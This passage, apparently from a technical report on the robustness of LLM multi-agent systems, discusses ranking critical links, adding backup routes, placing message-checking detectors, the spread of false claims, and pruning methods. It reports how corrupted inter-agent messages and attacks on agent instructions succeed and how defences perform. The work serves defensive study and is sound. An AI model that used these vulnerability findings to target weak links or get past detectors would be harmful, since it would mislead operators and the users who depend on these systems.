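Testing combinations catches more of these cases but takes more computation. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared removing one agent at a time with methods that test many combinations, as ways to rank whole agents. The rankings were usually similar, and removing one agent at a time used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. The rankings agreed much less in a business system where two agents had the same role.

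Asking a language model to predict what would happen without an agent costs even less, but Lu and colleagues found it unreliable. On a set of planning tasks, the predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success when the system failed. A safer way to save money is to reuse the part of a run before the changed message. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes methods that change one event and rerun only what follows. This saves the most for links that agents use late in a task.

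### Shortlisting links in large systems

In a system with 500 links, blanking each link once on each of 20 tasks takes 10,000 runs, or 50,000 with five repetitions. An operator could use betweenness or a local score to choose 50 links and probe only those, which would reduce the number of runs by 90%. But this would miss any critical link outside those 50.

In MESA's results, a shortlist of the top 20% of links by graph features would have included the entry points of only 24.9% of successful attacks, compared with 22.0% for a random shortlist. Even perfect probes couldn't have raised coverage above 24.9%. Graph scores may do better in large systems, where links differ more in position, but nobody has shown this for language-model agents.

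Engineers have tried similar shortcuts in other networks, with poor results. Tiwari, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Centrality-based Structural-Electrical Contingency Screening and Transmission Reinforcement Prioritization*, tested one on a model power grid with 46 lines. They set aside 11 lines whose loss would split the grid and ranked the other 35 by how much losing each one changed measures such as betweenness. This ranking correlated at only about 0.2 with the overloads that losing each line would cause.

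Road networks had the same problem. Knoop, Snelder and colleagues compared quick indicators of which roads would cause the worst delays if blocked in *Link-level Vulnerability Indicators for Real-World Networks*. The indicators picked different roads, and combining them didn't identify the worst ones either. Including the top roads from every indicator made the shortlist very long.

A direct test for agents would corrupt each link in turn, in a system small enough to make this practical but large enough for the scores to differ. With 100 links and 20 tasks, that takes 2,000 attack runs. Researchers could identify the ten links that do the most harm when corrupted, then count how many appear in the top 20 by betweenness and in the top 20 by subgraph overlap. A random shortlist of 20 would contain two of them on average, so a useful score would have to find many more. Using one set of tasks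 to choose the ten links and another to check them would reduce the influence of luck.

Until someone runs such a test, an operator who uses a shortlist should also probe some links outside it. Links that deliver a unique record or trigger a payment belong on the shortlist whatever their graph score. Probing a random sample of the rest gives a rough estimate of how many important links the shortlist missed. If an operator probes 50 of the 450 remaining links and finds none that matter, then with 95% confidence at most about 6% of the 450 matter, or about 27 links.

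## Guarding, duplicating or cutting the top links

A ranking shows an operator which links to deal with first, but the right response depends on the danger. If a link might fail, the operator can add a second route. If it might carry false messages, the operator can check them. If it might spread an error from agent to agent, the operator may have to limit or cut it, and the agents then lose whatever useful information it carried. These responses can conflict, since a second route also gives an error another way to spread.

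### Adding a second route

In the nine-agent example, 4–5 is no longer a bridge once agents 3 and 6 are linked. If 4–5 then fails, all 36 pairs of agents stay connected, and the average inverse path length is the same as in the original system with every link working, because 3–6 takes the place of 4–5.

The operator could add 8–9 instead:

| Link added | Remaining bridges | Average inverse path length, all links working | After losing 4–5 |
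|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4–5 and 1–9 | 0.627 | 0.403 |
| 3–6 | 1–9 | 0.667 | 0.627 |
| 8–9 | None | 0.671 | 0.604 |

Link 8–9 looks like the better choice because it removes both bridges. But if 4–5 fails, every message between the groups has to pass through agent 9. If agent 9's job is to hold order records, it would then also have to relay other agents' messages, including some it perhaps shouldn't see.

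A second route is useful only if it doesn't fail along with the first. A link between agents 4 and 6 would also remove the bridge, but both routes would depend on agent 4. Similarly, two links that run through the same message server would both fail if the server did. The agents also need instructions for using the backup. If nobody tells agent 3 to forward agent 4's messages when 4–5 fails, those messages won't reach the other group even though a route exists.

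A second route also does not protect against false content if agent 3 only repeats what agent 4 told it. The second group may even take the repetition as confirmation.

### Checking the messages

Li and colleagues tested whether MESA's ranking helps decide where to place the detector described at the start, which compares a message with the receiver's other evidence. They ran the tests on customer service with two models and five graph shapes. Redoing part of a task can change the result even if the detector does nothing useful, so they compared each run with a matching rerun in which the system withheld no messages.

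| Links checked | Attacks prevented | 95% confidence interval | Accuracy with no attack | Detector calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MESA's top 20% | 32.2% | 21.0–44.2% | 93.3% | 3,105 |
| Random 20% | 14.0% | 0.1–29.4% | 97.4% | 2,925 |
| MESA's top 40% | 33.1% | 17.7–47.7% | 92.0% | 6,008 |
| Random 40% | 21.6% | 7.4–38.4% | 94.7% | 5,944 |
| All | 34.0% | 15.6–53.5% | 90.9% | 13,990 |

Checking MESA's top fifth of the links prevented more than twice as many attacks as checking a random fifth, and nearly as many as checking every link. However, the intervals are wide because the experiment had only ten combinations of model and shape, and the intervals for MESA and random placement overlap when a fifth of the links are checked. Both were tested on the same ten combinations, so the overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, but MESA's true advantage could be much smaller or larger than 18.2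 percentage points. The results also don't show whether checking every link prevents more attacks than checking the top fifth.

MESA's placement reduced ordinary accuracy more than random placement did, although the detector flagged harmless messages at nearly the same rate (14.1% and 14.8%). The agents probably relied more on the messages sent over the top-ranked links, so withholding one by mistake did more harm.

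Whether this loss is acceptable depends on how common attacks are. Compared with random placement, MESA's placement gains 18.2 points on tasks with an attack that would otherwise succeed and loses 4.1 points on the rest. If all wrong answers are equally harmful, it is better overall only when more than about 18% of tasks contain such an attack. If 2% do, a successful attack has to be about 11 times as harmful as an ordinary error to justify MESA's placement. That may be true of a large fraudulent payment, but probably not of a small refund.

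The detector seems to be the main limit, since about two thirds of attacks got through even when it checked every link. One likely reason is that it needs other evidence to compare a message with. If a link delivers a record that the receiver gets from nowhere else, which is often what makes the link critical, the detector has little to compare it with. For such links, it would be safer to have the receiver look up the record directly or to have a person approve the action.

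An operator can also concentrate on links that an outsider could reach. Li and colleagues found that corrupting messages from internal agents, such as the supervisor, did the most damage, succeeding about 70% of the time in the ring. But an attacker would first have to take over such an agent or intercept its messages. Messages from the customer-facing and database agents are easier to influence, and attacks on them succeeded 5% to 18% of the time. When Li and colleagues allowed attacks only on reachable links, protecting the highest-ranked of these lowered the success rate from 16.3% to 10.4% in the hub but made no visible difference in the ring, hybrid or mesh.

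A fixed, predictable choice of links protects poorly against an attacker who knows it, and varying the choice between runs helps somewhat.

### Limiting spread

An error spreads when an agent accepts a false claim and repeats it to its contacts, some of whom repeat it too. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) studied how much an agent's position affects this spread. They simulated 10,000 agents that meet in pairs and try to agree on one of two words. Calling a language model at every meeting would have been too expensive, so the agents followed choice probabilities that earlier work had extracted from four models for every possible memory of the last five meetings.

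The whole population started out agreeing on one word. The researchers then made some agents use the other word no matter what, and looked for the smallest share of such committed agents that converted the rest in at least half of the runs. These are the medians across models and word pairs:

| Position of the committed agents | Network with large hubs | Network with few hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 2.6% | 6.4% |
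| Random agents | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Least-connected agents | 34.9% | 15.4% |

In the network with large hubs, 260 committed agents at the hubs could do what took 1,600 in random positions. Hubs never required more committed agents than random positions, although the share of agents that had to be committed varied a lot. For hubs, the mean share was 9.0%, more than three times the median.

Hubs probably have this influence because they take part in more meetings. In the network with large hubs, an agent with 55 links had about 13 meetings per round, while an agent with four links had about one. An operator might therefore weaken a hub's influence without cutting links, by capping how many messages it sends. Passaro and colleagues did not test such a cap.

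Cutting links throughout a network can make it easier to take over. When committed agents were in random positions, it usually took fewer of them to take over a sparse network than a fully connected one. With agents based on the model Phi-4, committed agents had to make up 12.8% of the population to overturn the preferred word when each agent had four links, and 28.8% when all were connected. This is possibly because an agent with only four contacts can end up, by chance, with mostly committed ones. Agents based on Llama showed the opposite pattern, with 30.7% needed at four links each and 23.7% when all were connected, so an operator can't assume that either kind of network is safer.

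Fewer links also mean fewer opinions to compare. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, calculated when a network can be both reliable and resistant to spread. In their model, each agent takes a majority vote over its own answer and those of its contacts, so more contacts make it more accurate. But more contacts also help errors to spread. If every agent has k links, an agent that believes a false claim converts an average of

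R = q × τ × k

others early on. Here τ is the average number of times it passes the claim along each link before correcting itself, and q is the probability that a receiver adopts the claim and repeats it. If R is above 1, the error tends to grow.

In their example, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time, and the vote has to be right at least 90% of the time. That takes 16 contacts per agent. With τ = 0.12, the results depend on how easily the agents believe each other:

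| Probability of adopting the claim, q | R with 16 links per agent | Links per agent that meet both requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | None |

In the last case, cutting links can't solve the problem, because any network sparse enough to stop the error is too sparse for reliable answers. The operator would have to lower q by making agents more sceptical, or lower τ by correcting errors sooner. Real systems may need more than 16 contacts, because the calculation assumes that agents make mistakes independently, but copies of the same model tend to make the same ones.

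The formula also assumes that each link carries a fixed number of messages. Niu and colleagues show that if each agent instead has a fixed total number of messages to divide among its contacts, R no longer depends on the number of links, because an agent with fewer links sends more messages over each one. An operator who cuts links to slow an error should therefore make sure that agents don't send more messages over the remaining links.

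Niu and colleagues also tested six agents running on the model grok-4.3, planting a false claim in one agent and counting how many of its direct contacts accepted it. The average was 0.667 with two links per agent, 1.333 with four and 1.667 with five, a third of the contacts in each case. This is weak evidence of how gullible agents are, because they were given reliability scores for their sources and followed them in all 420 decisions. Exactly two of the six agents had a source of their own that scored lower than the false report.

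Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how false and useful information spread among six agents running on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than current ones. The researchers made one agent give a wrong answer to 500 multiple-choice questions that the system had answered correctly, and gave one agent the right answer to 500 that it had answered incorrectly. A wrong answer had up to 19% less influence in a chain than in a fully connected graph, but a right answer had 10.5% more influence in the fully connected graph. Accuracy was highest in moderately sparse graphs, which had some of both advantages.

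This seems to contradict MESA's results, in which the chain was the most vulnerable shape and the mesh the least, but the tests differed. MESA's tests corrupted a single link between agents that held different records. Shen and colleagues corrupted a whole agent, and all their agents had the question. Even so, in a later test with GPT-4o, attacking one agent's instructions lowered accuracy by up to 11.8% in chains and trees. Having few links can keep an error from spreading, but it can also leave the final agent with no other source of information.

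Shen and colleagues recommend many links around accurate agents and few around those that often make mistakes. This is more useful than a target for the whole graph, because the operator can use it to decide which links to cut. If the operator doesn't know which agents are unreliable, betweenness is a reasonable guide, since it usually predicted simulated spreading better than the local scores it was compared with.

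Limiting a link is often better than cutting it. In Zhu's experiments, removing a coordinator's advice nearly eliminated policy violations but left many more ordinary tasks unfinished. If agent 5 needs only an order number and an amount from agent 4, the operator could restrict the link to those two fields. That would block a persuasive false argument, although a false amount could still get through.

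### Pruning to save tokens

Operators also cut links to save money. Several methods learn which links a system can do without. These methods may remove the backup links that protect the system against a failure.

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Cut the Crap*, introduced AgentPrune. It gives every link a weight, runs the system on a few tasks with different samples of links, and raises the weights of links that appear in successful runs. It then deletes the 30% or 50% of links with the lowest weights, all at once. They report that this reduced prompt tokens by 28.1% to 72.8% in two existing frameworks, with little change in accuracy. However, their token counts for one set of maths problems show reductions outside that range, of 12.4% for one framework and 74.8% for the other.

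The deletion rule doesn't require the agents to stay connected or to keep a second route. Suppose an operator adds link 3–6 as a backup for link 4–5. As long as 4–5 works, removing 3–6 hardly changes the answers, so a method that learns from normal runs may give 3–6 a low weight. Deleting 3–6 saves some tokens but turns 4–5 back into a bridge.

New bridges are likely even in a well-connected system. A five-agent mesh has ten two-way channels and no bridges. Deleting 30% of them leaves seven, and 20 of the 120 possible choices create a bridge. Deleting 50% leaves five. Of the 252 possible choices, 210 leave at least one bridge, 30 isolate an agent, and only 12 leave a ring, which has neither problem. AgentPrune doesn't delete at random, and messages passed between rounds can provide other routes, so these counts are not estimates of how often it creates bridges. They do show that deleting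 half the channels leaves little room for backup routes.

*AgentDropout* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea by removing the least useful agents from each round and then the least useful links. The method used 21.6% fewer prompt tokens and 18.4% fewer reply tokens than earlier methods. As the share of agents and links removed rose from 20% to 80%, the average score fell from 68.7 to 66.0, still slightly above the unpruned system's 65.7. As in the experiments with E2-Explainer, most of the communication wasn't needed for these tasks.

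Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) warn in *SafeSieve* that deleting the lowest-scoring links can remove critical paths. Their method, also called SafeSieve, first scores links by how well the agents' roles fit together, then gradually gives more weight to how often each link contributed to a correct answer. It sorts the agents into clusters, each with a central agent. It first deletes low-scoring links between clusters, unless they touch a central agent. If that doesn't reach the target, it deletes the lowest-scoring links anywhere.

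SafeSieve's clustering step keeps tight groups together, but a weak link between clusters may be the only route between them. If all links in the nine-agent example scored the same, link 4–5 would be safe from the first step because agents 4 and 5 have the most links and would both be central. A backup link between two agents that aren't central would not have this protection. On a set of 164 programming problems, SafeSieve scored 95.0%, compared with 93.1% when the clustering step was replaced by simply deleting the lowest-scoring links, a difference of about three problems.

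The robustness tests of these methods mostly concern bad agents, not lost links:

| Method | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPrune | An attack on agents' instructions in a complete graph | Accuracy of 83.9% with pruning and 78.4% without |
| AgentDropout | Different starting graphs | Higher accuracy and fewer tokens than without pruning |
| SafeSieve | Malicious agents, on three sets of tasks | Average accuracy fell by 1.2 points, compared with 2.2 for AgentDropout and 4.6 for AgentPrune |

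Pruning can therefore help against a bad agent, probably because the method learns to ignore it. These results don't show what happens if a remaining link fails, or if an agent starts to misbehave after pruning. Some evidence suggests that a heavily pruned system would cope badly. In tests by Zhang, Yue and colleagues, a chain lost up to 20.8% under attack.

It is also unclear how well the learned weights identify important links. Zhang, Yue and colleagues found that deleting 10% to 30% of links at random could improve accuracy by up to 2.83%. Shen and colleagues found that graphs from AgentPrune and AgentDropout were no better than moderately sparse random graphs at holding back errors while passing on useful information. But in their separate accuracy tests, both methods beat random graphs by about three points.

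An operator can avoid most of the danger by deleting links one at a time, first checking whether each deletion would create a new bridge and keeping the link if it would. For one-way links, the operator can instead check whether every important pair of agents would still have a route if any one link failed. Links for approvals, escalation or unique records should be exempt from pruning. A backup link can use few tokens, since the operator can keep link 3–6 in the configuration but instruct agents to use it only when link 4–5 fails.

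### When to rank again

Li and colleagues recommend refreshing the ranking whenever a component of the system changes. Not every change affects both the graph scores and the probes:

| Change | Graph scores | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| An agent or link is new or gone | Recalculate | Repeat |
| Agents use different routes | Recalculate on the links now in use | Repeat |
| A role, tool or record moves to another agent | Same, unless the routes change | Repeat |
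| A new model replaces the old one | Same, unless the routes change | Repeat |

A new model is the easiest of these changes to overlook because the graph can look the same even though the agents may behave very differently. In Li and colleagues' customer-service hierarchy, accuracy without an attack was 40% with Llama-3.1-8B and 100% with Gemma-4-E4B. A link may become less critical if the new supervisor detects contradictions, or more critical if it accepts every message.

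In small systems, software can recalculate the graph scores after every configuration change. Probes take more work, so after a small change the operator could repeat them on the current top links and the links around the change, and run the full set later.

If agents create routes as they work, Li and colleagues suggest scoring types of route that recur, or updating the scores during the work.

The operator's own repairs also count as changes. Adding link 3–6 leaves 1–9 as the only bridge in the nine-agent system, so the next backup may belong there. If 4–5 later fails, the operator needs a new ranking to use until that link is back in service.
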